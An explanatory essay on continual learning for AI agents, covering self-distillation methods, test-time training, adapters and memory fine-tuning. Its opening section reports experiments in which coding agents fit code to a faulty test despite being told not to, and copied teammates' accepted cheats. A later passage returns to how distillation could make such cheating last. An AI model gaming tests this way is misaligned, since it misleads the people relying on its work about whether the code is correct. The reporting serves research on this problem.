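Having its work accepted can mislead an agent even when no user is flattered and no weights change. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as an agent. Most used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Every agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if the task was impossible.

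When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's latest code, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it hadn't. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels to separate the effect of the label from the effect of the code. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the file also included a note that auditors had later overturned the approval. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway. So agents treat acceptance partly as permission, but the cheat also shows them a method that worked when every honest solution in the file had failed.

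The habit carried over to a new problem within the same conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. The effect was much weaker when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's written notes, at 39% compared with 32%. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

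These agents learned in context, so the experiments don't show that live training would make cheating permanent. Vaid leaves open what happens when an accepted cheat gets into a shared memory or a training set. But a system that retrains on accepted work would collect these examples, and Composer's broken tool calls show that a model can also learn such tricks in its weights. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. Early warnings also helped. When an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it.

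### A trial against a frozen copy

To find out whether a model learns something worthwhile from real use, researchers need a randomised trial that measures outcomes the training never rewarded. They could recruit several hundred firms and randomly assign each to one of three copies of the same model. The first copy would keep updating its weights from what users accept, correct and undo. The second would stay frozen. The third would get as much extra training as the first, but on simulated tasks, to check whether any extra training would have helped. All three would have the same notes and context windows, so any difference between them would have to come from the weights.

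For software, the outcomes might be defects that customers report within six months and code that another programmer has to rewrite. For bookkeeping, they might be the entries an auditor corrects at the end of the year. These figures would be kept out of both the reward and the decision to release a new version, and the people who collected them wouldn't know which copy a firm had. Companies already measure some similar outcomes. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new Copilot model increased "accepted and retained characters" by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. Text that programmers keep is better evidence than text they accept, but it is still far from proof that the program works.

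If the updated copy beats both others on defects and audit corrections, and its lead grows over the months, then use is supplying supervision that simulated practice doesn't. If users accept more of its work but auditors find just as many errors, the model has learned to please users. A trial with shared weights would test only lessons that firms have in common. To test local learning, researchers would update a separate copy at each firm, then try it on new work both there and at a similar firm whose work it wasn't trained on. A copy that had learned its own firm's practices should do better there than at the other firm.

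## The case for self-distillation

An assistant learns quickly from a note about tax code R20 in its context, but the lesson is lost once the note is gone. Training the model's weights makes the lesson last, but it is slow. Self-distillation is meant to be both quick and lasting. It trains the model to behave without the note the way it already behaves with it.

Self-distillation appeals to people who worry about the supervision gap because it can train a model without a score. It requires informative text, such as a colleague's correction, an error message or a finished example, and a model that can draw the right lesson from it. Cursor already uses self-distillation to correct individual mistakes in Composer 2.5's long attempts. Supporters of the method hope to use it to teach whole skills.

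### Marking an answer with hindsight

In the usual version, on-policy self-distillation, each training step has three parts:

1. The model receives a task and writes an answer. In this role it is the student.
2. A copy of the same model, the teacher, receives the task along with some privileged context, such as the bookkeeper's note. The teacher writes nothing. It reads the student's answer and calculates, at each position, how likely every possible next token is in light of the extra context.
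3. Training changes the student's weights so that its probabilities move towards the teacher's.

Let $x$ be the task, $c$ the privileged context and $y$ the student's answer, with $y_t$ the token at position $t$. Training minimises the KL divergence between student and teacher, added up along the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\sum_t D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\bar\pi(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

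Here $\pi_\theta$ gives the student's probabilities and $\bar\pi$ the teacher's, which stay fixed during each update. The same training can also be written as reinforcement learning, with a separate reward for each token:

$$r_t=\log\frac{\bar\pi(y_t\mid x,c,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The reward is positive if the extra context makes the token more likely, negative if less likely, and zero if the context makes no difference.

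Suppose the student has reached the tax code on a Danish invoice, and only two tokens can come next.

| | R20 | S20 |
|---|---|---|
| Student, without the note | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Teacher, with the note | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Reward if the student writes it | ln(0.8/0.2) = +1.39 | ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 |

The reverse KL divergence, which weights each token by the student's probability, is 0.2 × (−1.39) + 0.8 × 1.39, or 0.83 nats. The student's average reward is the negative of this divergence, so raising the reward shrinks the divergence. When the student also gives R20 a probability of 0.8, both rewards are zero and the student has nothing left to learn from this note.

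A penalty helps less with a real vocabulary, which has more than a hundred thousand tokens. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, point out that lowering the score of a bad token doesn't identify a good one. The update mostly raises other tokens to which the student already gave a high probability, so if R20's probability was almost zero before, it barely increases. Most versions therefore compare the two models' probabilities for all tokens, or for the hundred or so most likely, rather than only for the token the student wrote.

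### A reward that nobody wrote

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, explain why this log ratio deserves to be called a reward. Imagine that someone did have a reward $r$ for the task, and trained the model to maximise it with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from its current version, $\pi_k$. The ideal result has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_k(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(y,x)/\beta\big)$$

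Rearranging it gives the reward in terms of the two models:

$$r(y,x)=\beta\,\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_k(y\mid x)}+\text{constant}$$

Nobody has $\pi^*$, because finding it is the purpose of the training. Shenfeld and colleagues assume that the current model behaves roughly like $\pi^*$ when given a good demonstration in context. Replacing $\pi^*$ in the formula with the model given that demonstration yields the log ratio above, summed over the answer. The algebra is sound, so whether the method works depends on the assumption.

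Supervised fine-tuning would instead raise the probability of every token in the bookkeeper's example, including turns of phrase that don't matter, and would train the model only along the path the bookkeeper took. When the model later does the task itself, its first small mistake puts it in a situation the examples don't cover, and in the worst case the total error grows with the square of the task's length. Self-distillation trains the student in the situations its own actions lead to.

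GRPO also trains on the model's own attempts, but gives every token in an attempt the same credit. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a small example. A user asked a model for a Python function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n, and the model wrote a correct one. The user then replied, "Don't include n." Given this reply, the teacher's predictions differed from the student's almost only at the few tokens that made the range include n, although the reply contained no corrected code. A failed attempt can therefore produce a precise correction, even when every attempt in the group has failed and GRPO would provide no learning signal.

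The teacher's weights need to change more slowly than the student's. When Hübotter and colleagues always used the latest student as the teacher, accuracy on coding problems peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down. A teacher kept at the starting weights gave 48.8%, and a running average of the student's recent weights gave 49.3%. If the teacher changes as fast as the student, small random changes in the student feed into the teacher and then back into the student.

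### What the teacher sees

Early in 2026, four groups published versions of the method that differ mainly in the privileged context. Shenfeld and colleagues use a demonstration, and Hübotter and colleagues use feedback. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, use the worked solution to a mathematics problem. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, use lessons a model wrote down after earlier tasks.

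| Method | What the teacher sees | What training requires |
|---|---|---|
| SDFT (self-distillation fine-tuning) | A demonstration of the task at hand | An expert response for every training task |
| OPSD (on-policy self-distillation) | A worked solution | Problems with solutions |
| SDPO (self-distillation policy optimisation) | Error messages, or a successful attempt by the same model | Something that tests attempts and reports what happened |
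| On-policy context distillation | Lessons from other tasks | Earlier attempts, with or without answers |

Methods lower in the table come closer to learning on the job, where an assistant always has a record of its earlier attempts but the employer rarely has an expert response for every task.

### Learning from demonstrations

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, on university-level chemistry, software tool calls, and medical questions. They compared SDFT with supervised fine-tuning on the same responses. To measure forgetting, they averaged the model's scores on six standard tests of general ability. The original model averaged 65.5.

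| Skill | Score before training | After fine-tuning | After SDFT | General ability after fine-tuning | General ability after SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medicine | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

SDFT taught each skill better and did much less damage, though it took about four times as long. Shenfeld and colleagues then trained one model on the three skills in turn. With SDFT, the model kept each skill while learning the next, whereas with fine-tuning, each skill faded as soon as training moved on. Their chart shows this pattern but not how many points the model lost, because it sets the original model's score to 0 and the best score either method reached to 1. Three skills are also far fewer than an employee picks up in a year, so the experiment doesn't show whether the result would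 hold over dozens of rounds.

SDFT also worked when the demonstrations gave only a final answer. Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 31.2% on the medical questions. Fine-tuning on bare answers shortened its reasoning and cut the score to 23.5%. SDFT instead raised the score to 43.7%, because the teacher was given the answer but still reasoned in the model's usual way.

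These results don't show that a model can learn without a checker, because GPT-4o wrote the chemistry demonstrations and the researchers kept only the responses that matched the answer key.

### Learning from feedback

SDPO comes closer to ordinary work, where people more often get an error message than a worked solution. Hübotter and colleagues tested it with Qwen3-8B on 131 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The teacher saw what went wrong when the student's program ran, and it also saw a correct program if another attempt had produced one. SDPO scored 48.8%, against 41.2% for GRPO, and matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Both methods trained on the same problems they were scored on, with half of each problem's tests hidden during training, so these scores are weak evidence of performance on new problems.

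A separate comparison tested SDPO and GRPO on held-out questions in science and tool use. In SDPO's training, the teacher was given only a successful attempt by the same model. SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%, and SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's. In one chemistry answer, the model trained with GRPO wrote "Wait" 25 times and picked the wrong option.

Part of SDPO's advantage over GRPO came from using more information, and part from giving each token its own reward. When the researchers averaged the token rewards into one number per attempt, the form GRPO uses, SDPO still did better, but by a smaller margin.

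In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B on a single problem at a time, using nine problems it almost never solved and allowing up to 2,750 attempts at each. Independent attempts found a solution in 41.5% of runs. Keeping the feedback from earlier attempts in the context did worse, at 35.6%, perhaps because the context filled up after about a thousand attempts. Training on the feedback after every batch of 16 attempts found a solution in 53.2% of runs. The method still needed a program that could recognise success, but until the first success, the model had only error messages to learn from.

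### How good is the teacher?

Shenfeld and colleagues checked their central assumption on the tool-use task. Without a demonstration, the model chose the right call 42% of the time. With one, it was right every time, and its reasoning was valid in all 50 cases they read by hand. The model with the demonstration, which serves as the teacher, also stayed fairly close to the original model, at a distance of 0.68 nats, while a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations had moved 1.26 nats away. They see this as one reason SDFT forgets less.

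The rise from 42% to 100% is less impressive than it looks, because the demonstration showed the correct call for the same request. The result shows that the model can read an answer and produce sensible steps that lead to it. A bookkeeping assistant needs a teacher that can read about a Danish invoice and then handle a Portuguese one correctly, which is harder.

Small models make poor teachers even when given the answer. On chemistry, SDFT did worse than fine-tuning for a model with 3 billion weights, but it did better by 4 points at 7 billion and by 7 points at 14 billion. SDPO also did worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion weights. This trend favours self-distillation, since the leading models are far larger than these.

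A student can outscore the teacher it started with, at least when the teacher improves along with it. In SDPO's coding runs, the student ended well above the initial teacher. On most of the hardest problems, the initial teacher never produced a correct program after one round of feedback, but training on its judgements eventually led to solutions. A teacher that can't solve a problem can still correctly identify the line that caused a crash.

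However, self-distillation is also limited by how well the model understands what it reads. Without that understanding, the teacher can't favor better tokens than the student does. If a customer sends an angry email about the price and the assistant wrongly concludes that its reply should have been longer, self-distillation will train it to write longer replies and give it no way to detect the mistake. On CL-bench, leading models often failed to apply material they had in front of them, which suggests that such mistakes are common in unfamiliar subjects.

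The student also copies habits that make sense only for the teacher. Some of Shenfeld and colleagues' models began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text" when they had been given no text. Ignoring the first few tokens during training fixed this, though the researchers call it a heuristic. They also found it hard to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons first, because the teacher tends to answer directly too.

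### New information or a reminder

A student can improve because the privileged context contained new information, or because training brought out an ability it already had. An assistant can learn how a particular firm works only from new information.

One of Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments clearly put new information into the weights. They collected Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model couldn't have known about, and had GPT-5 write questions and answers from them. The original model got nothing right. After SDFT, it answered 89% of questions fully and correctly without an article in its context, compared with 80% after fine-tuning and 9% after ordinary next-word training on the articles. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid that year, the SDFT model scored 98% and the fine-tuned model 80%. A model given the right article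 with each question scored 91% on the direct questions and 100% on the indirect ones.

Even here, strict accuracy fell from 89% to 75% when the teacher saw only the article, without worked answers. A workplace produces plenty of documents, but someone or something has to turn them into good questions with good answers.

In mathematics, the evidence points the other way. Zhao and colleagues report that OPSD raised an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model's average score on three competitions from 61.8% to 64.8%, while GRPO raised it to 64.0%. Those are the best scores during training; after a fixed 100 steps, OPSD scored 63.4%. OPSD also took much less compute, with one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, where GRPO used eight of up to 16,000. But the student may have learned little from the solutions shown to its teacher. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*,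 repeated the training with less and less in the teacher's context. With 4 and 8 billion weights, a teacher that saw only the final answer produced results within 0.2 points of one that saw the full solution.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) compares correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems as context for the teacher, and concludes that nobody has to check them. If training works with wrong solutions, the student can't be learning mainly from their content. *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026) argues that the teachers act as switches that turn thinking on. Zhao and colleagues' set-up makes that plausible, because their teacher ran with Qwen3's thinking mode on and their student ran with it off. The student could have picked up a way of working from the teacher regardless of what the solution contained.

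SDFT's skill experiments fall somewhere between these cases. Shenfeld and colleagues gave each model up to 128 tries per question and counted it as successful if any try was right. A model that had only become more consistent would lose its lead over the original model as the tries increased, because the original would eventually produce the same answers. SDFT kept its lead throughout, which is decent evidence that it did more than make the model more consistent. The result can't show how much of the improvement came from the demonstrations and how much from practice.

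### Can a closed loop teach itself?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that language models could invent useful new concepts and train them into their own weights without outside input. He accepts that open-ended self-distillation would count as real continual learning, since the weights change, but he doesn't expect it to work. When another commenter pointed to a system making progress in mathematics, he answered that it relied on a proof checker to identify valid proofs, so it did have outside input.

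Several methods now work without a checker. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* (2026), the model answers a question several times and treats the most common answer as correct. The teacher sees one of the attempts that reached that answer, and training corrects the attempts that didn't. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the same idea. This works when the model gives the correct answer more often than any single wrong answer. If it gives the right code 40% of the time and the same wrong code 50% of the time, the wrong code is treated as correct, and training makes the mistake more common.

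Davion and Rui (2026), in *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, tested contexts that a model had written and selected for itself by majority vote. Training the model on its own demonstrations or feedback improved accuracy on logic puzzles and on questions that require several facts, but brought no clear gain on hard mathematics. They trained each version only once, so small differences are weak evidence.

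Ye and colleagues went further and had the model learn from other tasks. It solved 30 mathematics problems and wrote general lessons after each without knowing whether its answer was right. It then acted as the teacher, with those lessons in its context. The student's accuracy on new problems rose from 75.0% to 79.7% with no lessons in its context. This somewhat overstates the gain, because the researchers picked the version of the student that scored best on the test.

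So closed loops can improve a model, which is more than some sceptics expected. But Byrnes's claim was about new concepts, and the published example lessons contain none. One lesson recommends the shoelace formula for the area of a polygon, and another is that remainders often repeat in cycles. The model had already learned these things in pretraining and benefited from being reminded of them.

The same paper's game experiments are more relevant to a job. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a small grid without falling into holes, and the researchers left out some of the rules so that the model had to work them out by playing. The model wrote lessons from its games, and distilling them raised its success rate from 6.3% to 26.5%. The original model reached 20.2% with the lessons in its context. Distillation helped even though one of the lessons wrongly calls the holes walls. The information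 came from outside the model, because the game responded to every move. Byrnes's objection therefore doesn't apply here, and it wouldn't apply to an assistant that learned from a firm's replies, corrections and rejected invoices. The objection does count against the hope that a model could educate itself in a data centre without outside information.

### Choosing what to show

More context doesn't always make a better teacher. Tian and colleagues gave the teacher hints of 18 to 39 tokens instead of full solutions, which averaged 657 tokens. Each hint named a method, described the problem in general terms or gave only its category. The best hints beat the full solution by 1.4 points in the 4-billion-weight model and 1.6 in the 8-billion-weight model. A full solution may tie the teacher to one approach when the student has reasonably taken another. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion weights,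 did best with the full solution, presumably because it couldn't make much use of a hint.

Records of past work need even more care when used as context. When Ye and colleagues put previous problems and answers into the context unedited, accuracy on new problems fell from 75.1% to 70.5%. Lessons extracted from the same kind of record raised it to 77.4%. Hübotter and colleagues found that repeating the student's failed attempt in the teacher's prompt lowered the trained student's score from 48.3% to 44.5%, because the teacher tended to be biased toward that attempt.

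Davion and Rui measured how far different contexts make a model drift from its starting point. They trained 27 versions, varying the kind of context the teacher saw (a demonstration, feedback or a reworded question) and who wrote it. Changing the kind of context typically changed the drift per token by a factor of 7.2, while changing the writer changed it by a factor of 1.4. Demonstrations from a larger model lowered accuracy on hard mathematics by 7.7 points.

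Their results also weaken the argument that less drift means less forgetting. Average scores on five older tests never moved by more than 3 points, and drift per token barely predicted which versions lost the most. Total drift over the whole answer was a better predictor. The two measures can differ widely, because a model that answers in five tokens can drift far on each token without drifting far in total. SDFT's lower drift (0.68 nats versus 1.26) may therefore be only part of the reason it forgets less.

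### When the context comes back

After training, the bookkeeper's note about R20 will probably still be in the assistant's files, and rereading it could make the assistant less accurate. In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models in 14 combinations of model and task, then gave them back the context they had learned from. Accuracy fell in 8 of the 14, and models got questions wrong that they had answered correctly without the context.

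This can happen because the loss function compares the student without the context to the teacher with it, and doesn't constrain what the student does when it is given the context too. Training has already built the context's effect into the weights, so adding the context applies that effect a second time. In some of the other combinations, the context still helped, which means the student hadn't fully absorbed it.

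Wang and colleagues' remedy is to add a second term to the loss that penalises the student if its answer with the context differs from its answer without it. This requires one extra pass through the model per training step. In 12 of the 14 combinations, the context then turned fewer correct answers into wrong ones, with an average reduction of 7.2 percentage points. Firms that use both written notes and self-distillation in a system therefore have to test the two together.

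### Distilling an approved week

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel suggests using self-distillation to move an agent's approved week of work into the weights. The base model would be trained to match the predictions the agent makes after that week's experience, but without the week in its context. Patel prefers this to reinforcement learning because it needs no verifiable reward and gives feedback on every token. He also prefers it to training the model to imitate the transcript, because he thinks people don't get better at a job by memorising everything that happened there.

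This would ease the credit assignment problem, because the thumbs-up would be used only to decide whether to distil the week at all, and the teacher would provide the feedback on individual actions. If the agent was rude to a supplier on Tuesday and was told about it on Thursday, a teacher with both days in its context could penalise the rude sentence and leave the rest alone.

The published experiments are still far from this. At Epoch AI's estimate of 100,000 tokens a day, a working week of text is half a million tokens, which fits in current context windows. The lessons that Ye and colleagues distilled in mathematics took up at most 16,384 tokens, about a thirtieth as much, and unedited records made their model worse. A weekly system would probably need a good summary first, so the problem of knowing what to write down would remain.

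The student would also need something to practise on. On-policy training uses the student's own attempts, made without the week's experience in its context, but the week's record only shows what the agent did with that experience. The student can retry a single email or invoice, but in a negotiation its first different sentence would have led to a different reply, which nobody has. Patel adds in a footnote that once the student has made a mistake, everything after it follows from the mistake, and the teacher's advice there is of little use. He suggests having the teacher rewrite the attempt from the error onwards. Zhao and colleagues may have run into the same problem, since letting the student write 4,096 tokens instead of 1,024 brought no consistent gain.

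Users can also give a thumbs-up to the wrong lesson. In Vaid's experiments, agents that saw a cheat accepted nearly always cheated. If such an agent served as the teacher, distillation could make its habit of cheating last beyond the session. A small adapter for each firm would keep conflicting lessons apart, and Davion and Rui, among others, have trained adapters by self-distillation. But each of their runs used 3,200 different questions, which a small firm would take a long time to produce.

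### A lesson with no answer key

Each existing experiment tests part of what a workplace requires. The disaster articles contained facts missing from the model's earlier training, and the model used those facts without the articles, but it trained on questions with known answers. In Frozen Lake, the model found the lessons itself and applied them on new boards, but the game shows whether the model succeeded, which makes it about as easy to check as a task can be.

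A test of the full claim would need a lesson that comes up during real work, is absent from the training data and has no checker. Suppose a firm's accountant mentions that she treats the costs of a café that hasn't opened yet differently from those of the firm's other cafés, and explains why over several messages. After the assistant finished the week's work, the developer would distil its experience without any score for the accounts. The assistant would then face new cases that call for the same judgement, such as the deposit on a warehouse lease, without access to the week's record. Accountants who didn't know which system had done the work would grade the results, and their grades would not be used in training.

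The same cases would go to three other versions of the model. One would be left untouched as the stateless baseline. Another would have the week's record in its context, to show how much there was to learn. The third would have had the same training on a different firm's week, to reveal any gain that came from the training making the model think more carefully. If the untouched model scored 50, the model with the record 70 and the distilled model 65, distillation would have kept three-quarters of the record's benefit. If the model trained on the other firm's week also scored 65, the distilled model's gain would not have come from the accountant's remarks.

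## The case for new continual-learning methods

With self-distillation, the model still works with frozen weights, and a developer occasionally runs a training job afterwards to put some of what it learned into them. Some researchers think a system needs weights that change while it works if it is going to learn a job, and that the ordinary transformer wasn't built for that.

### Learning without a training phase

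Richard Sutton holds the strongest version of this view. Constantin's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026) reports that he left Keen, the AI company of game developer John Carmack, in July 2026. He then set up Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that nobody used to need the phrase "continual learning", because all learning is continual. People keep learning throughout their lives, rather than learning first and only acting afterwards.

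Sutton and Javed's main argument is what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can only approximate it. The best approximation depends on where the agent is and what is happening there. A bookkeeping assistant that never changes has to be ready for every firm at once, while one that kept learning could fit itself to one firm and adjust again when that firm replaced its software. A larger frozen model has the same problem because it is still tiny compared with the world. They also call synthetic data "a big mistake", which fits the hypothesis because a generator can't supply information about the world that it never captured.

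钟 (2026) explains in *年近70，强化学习之父Sutton创业成立Oak Lab，向LLM范式宣战* that Oak Lab plans to use a design called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a multi-step course of action, such as getting an invoice approved, that the agent can treat as a single choice. The knowledge is a model of the agent's surroundings that predicts the long-run results of its actions, so the agent can plan with it.

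Richard Sutton's new research lab hopes to one day create an agent with a trillion parameters that learns in real time on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses (Nichols, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*). A single H100, a common data-centre chip, draws up to 700 watts. The agent has not been built, so the case for new methods rests on argument for now.

The big world hypothesis gives a good reason for an AI system to keep changing during use, but the change need not be in its weights. An assistant that keeps notes on a firm is also adjusting continually to a world too big for it to represent fully. Silver and Sutton themselves counted adaptation in context as learning. The case for new learning methods therefore also has to show that notes and context leave out something important.

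### When each lesson makes the next one easier

In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Andrew Lampinen argues that researchers have spent too much time on stopping networks from forgetting and too little on how learning one thing helps with learning another. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts picks up the next one faster, and learning it may also deepen her understanding of earlier ones. Lampinen thinks language models are weakest at this kind of cumulative learning. They have trained on an enormous number of tasks, yet they can't necessarily learn a new field as efficiently and reliably as that related experience should allow.

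Cumulative transfer is a stricter standard than not forgetting. Suppose an assistant needs 40 corrections before it can handle its first client's accounts. If it can still handle the first nine clients' accounts but needs another 40 corrections for the tenth, it has remembered what it was taught but learned nothing about how to take on a new client. With cumulative transfer, it would need fewer corrections for each new client.

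Lampinen sees two ways forward. The first is to combine existing methods, so that a system writes notes, retrieves them when needed and distils them into its weights. He thinks the obstacles to this are often practical, such as the expense of updating weights frequently or differently for each user, and that they may ease as smaller models become more capable. The second is to remove the sharp boundary between learning in context and learning in the weights. Brains have no such boundary, because their connections change over periods from milliseconds to a lifetime.

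He also allows that continual learning may not be necessary for any particular goal. A language model might learn a new field less efficiently than a mathematician does and still produce new insights in it.

Four families of methods try to move the boundary. Each changes a different part of the model.

| Method | What changes | When | What the training aims at | Size of main test models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
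| End-to-end test-time training | Some of the weights in the last quarter of the layers | After every 1,000 tokens or so | Predicting the text the model is reading | Up to 3 billion weights |
| Doc-to-LoRA | A small adapter | Once per document | Answering as if the document were in context | 2 billion |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | About 500 slots in a memory of a million | After each new fact | Predicting paraphrases of the fact | 1.3 billion |
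| Sleep | Small new modules in slower layers | At set intervals | Keeping recent knowledge, then practising it | 1 to 8 billion |

### Updating weights while reading

People can benefit from a lecture years later without remembering its first word. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, want a model to read like that, by compressing the text into its weights as it goes. Their model pays attention only to the last 8,000 tokens. To use anything earlier, it trains on the text. It reads a batch of $b$ tokens, about a thousand, measures its prediction error $\ell_t$ on each, and adjusts its weights $W$ before going on:

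$$W_i=W_{i-1}-\eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{batch }i}\nabla\ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

Here $\eta$ sets the step size. The updates change only the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network's blocks. Each of those blocks also has a second feed-forward layer that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

Researchers had tried training on the input before, with modest results. The new part is how Tandon and colleagues choose the starting weights, $W_0$. Ordinary pretraining looks for weights that predict well if nobody changes them. This method looks for weights that predict well when the model keeps updating them:

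$$\min_{W_0}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_i\;\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{batch }i}\ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

The model predicts each batch before training on it, so it hasn't seen the answers when it predicts. This kind of training, which prepares a model to learn, is called meta-learning. In a small trial using networks without attention layers, updating an ordinarily trained network helped only slightly, while updating a meta-trained one made it perform almost as well as full attention.

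The largest model had 3 billion weights. With 128,000 tokens of a book in context, it predicted the text slightly better than a standard transformer and processed it 2.7 times as fast. A model with the same 8,000-token window but no updates fell behind as the context grew, so the updates were carrying useful information forward.

Some of the lead over the standard transformer appears within the first thousand tokens, before any update, so that part has another cause. Tandon and colleagues suggest that a frozen model has to be ready for every possible continuation, while theirs only has to be good at the present passage, which is the big world hypothesis on a small scale.

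The same model recalls details poorly. When the researchers hid a number in 128,000 tokens of text, the standard transformer found it 86% of the time. Their model found it 5% of the time, the same as the windowed model that made no updates. Tax code R20 is this kind of detail, so an assistant built this way might absorb how a firm generally writes and works but would still need to look up the code.

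Two other limits matter for learning a job. The model's weights reset to $W_0$ before each document, so in these experiments nothing it learns from one document carries over to the next. The model also learned how to update itself by training on web pages and books, which seldom show someone making a mistake, being told about it and doing better the next time. Records of that kind might teach it a more useful way to update, but companies would have to collect them. Training also takes 3.4 times as long as usual on 8,000-token texts, though Tandon and colleagues think they could avoid most of the extra time by starting from an existing transformer.

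### Writing an adapter in one pass

An adapter leaves the model's own weights alone. In a LoRA, the most common type, a large matrix of weights $W$ gets a correction made from two thin matrices:

$$W'=W+\alpha BA$$

In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, one such $W$ contains about 21 million numbers, while $A$ and $B$ together contain only 92,000 if each is 8 numbers across. Developers normally produce an adapter by training it. Training one on a single short passage by self-distillation, with 100 practice questions, takes over ten minutes.

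In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to predict the adapter. Gemma reads the document once, and the second network, which has 309 million weights, turns Gemma's internal activations into $A$ and $B$ for every layer. They trained this network on a large collection of documents with questions, to reduce the KL divergence between Gemma with the document in context and Gemma with the adapter. After that training, converting a new document into an adapter takes less than a second.

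On SQuAD, a reading test, Gemma with the adapter reached 82.5% of the score it gets with the passage in its context. On a set of 100 examples, the adapter reached 87% of the score with the passage, compared with 65% for the ten-minute method. It also worked on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, although the longest text in its training had 2,344.

These scores are below 100%, so the main benefit is efficiency. A model will usually do better by rereading the passage when that is practical. On two long-document tests, Gemma did slightly better with the adapter and the text together than with the text alone, but its context window is only 8,000 tokens, so it had to read shortened texts. Charakorn and colleagues also suspect that their adapters make the model treat every later question as being about the document, which would be a problem for an assistant that has other tasks. And because the second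 network stops learning when its training ends, it does not get better at absorbing documents as it processes more of them.

The method now applies to large models too. In *Internalizer*, Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) built a similar system for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. The largest model in earlier work of this type had 14 billion. To save compute, they first trained the second network with five models of 1 to 3 billion weights. They then connected it to the large model through thin new layers and trained those layers before training the whole second network, which took about three days on 64 chips. With an adapter made from a document of up to 4,096 tokens, the model correctly predicted 84.9% of the document's tokens, given the true text up to each point, compared with 63.4% without the adapter.

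At 8,192 tokens the benefit had nearly disappeared, and at 16,384 the adapter made the model much worse, with only 22 to 25% of its predictions correct. Devine and colleagues have so far tested only whether the model can reproduce a document. Success at this is weak evidence that the method is useful, because cartridges trained only to reproduce a text made a model worse at answering other questions.

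### Changing a few memory slots

Training on one new fact normally changes weights that the model uses for thousands of other things. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) uses a model in which one layer is a lookup table of a million slots, each holding 1,024 numbers. For each token, the model does four lookups, each of which reads only a few dozen slots. Training on a new fact changes only the slots that matter most for that fact.

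It finds them with a formula from document search. Let $c(i)$ be how often the new batch of text uses slot $i$, and $n_i$ the number of batches, out of 1,000 taken from ordinary pretraining text, that use it:

$$\text{score}(i)=\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\,\log\frac{1001}{n_i+1}$$

A slot that helps with grammar appears in every ordinary batch, so the logarithm is zero and the slot is left unchanged. The logarithm is 4.6 for a slot that appears in only nine ordinary batches. The system trains the 500 highest-scoring slots to predict paraphrases of the fact.

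Lin and colleagues taught 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, to a model with 1.3 billion weights. With their method, the model's score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% when they trained a LoRA and 89% when they trained all the weights. The model learned the new facts at least as well with their method as with the other two.

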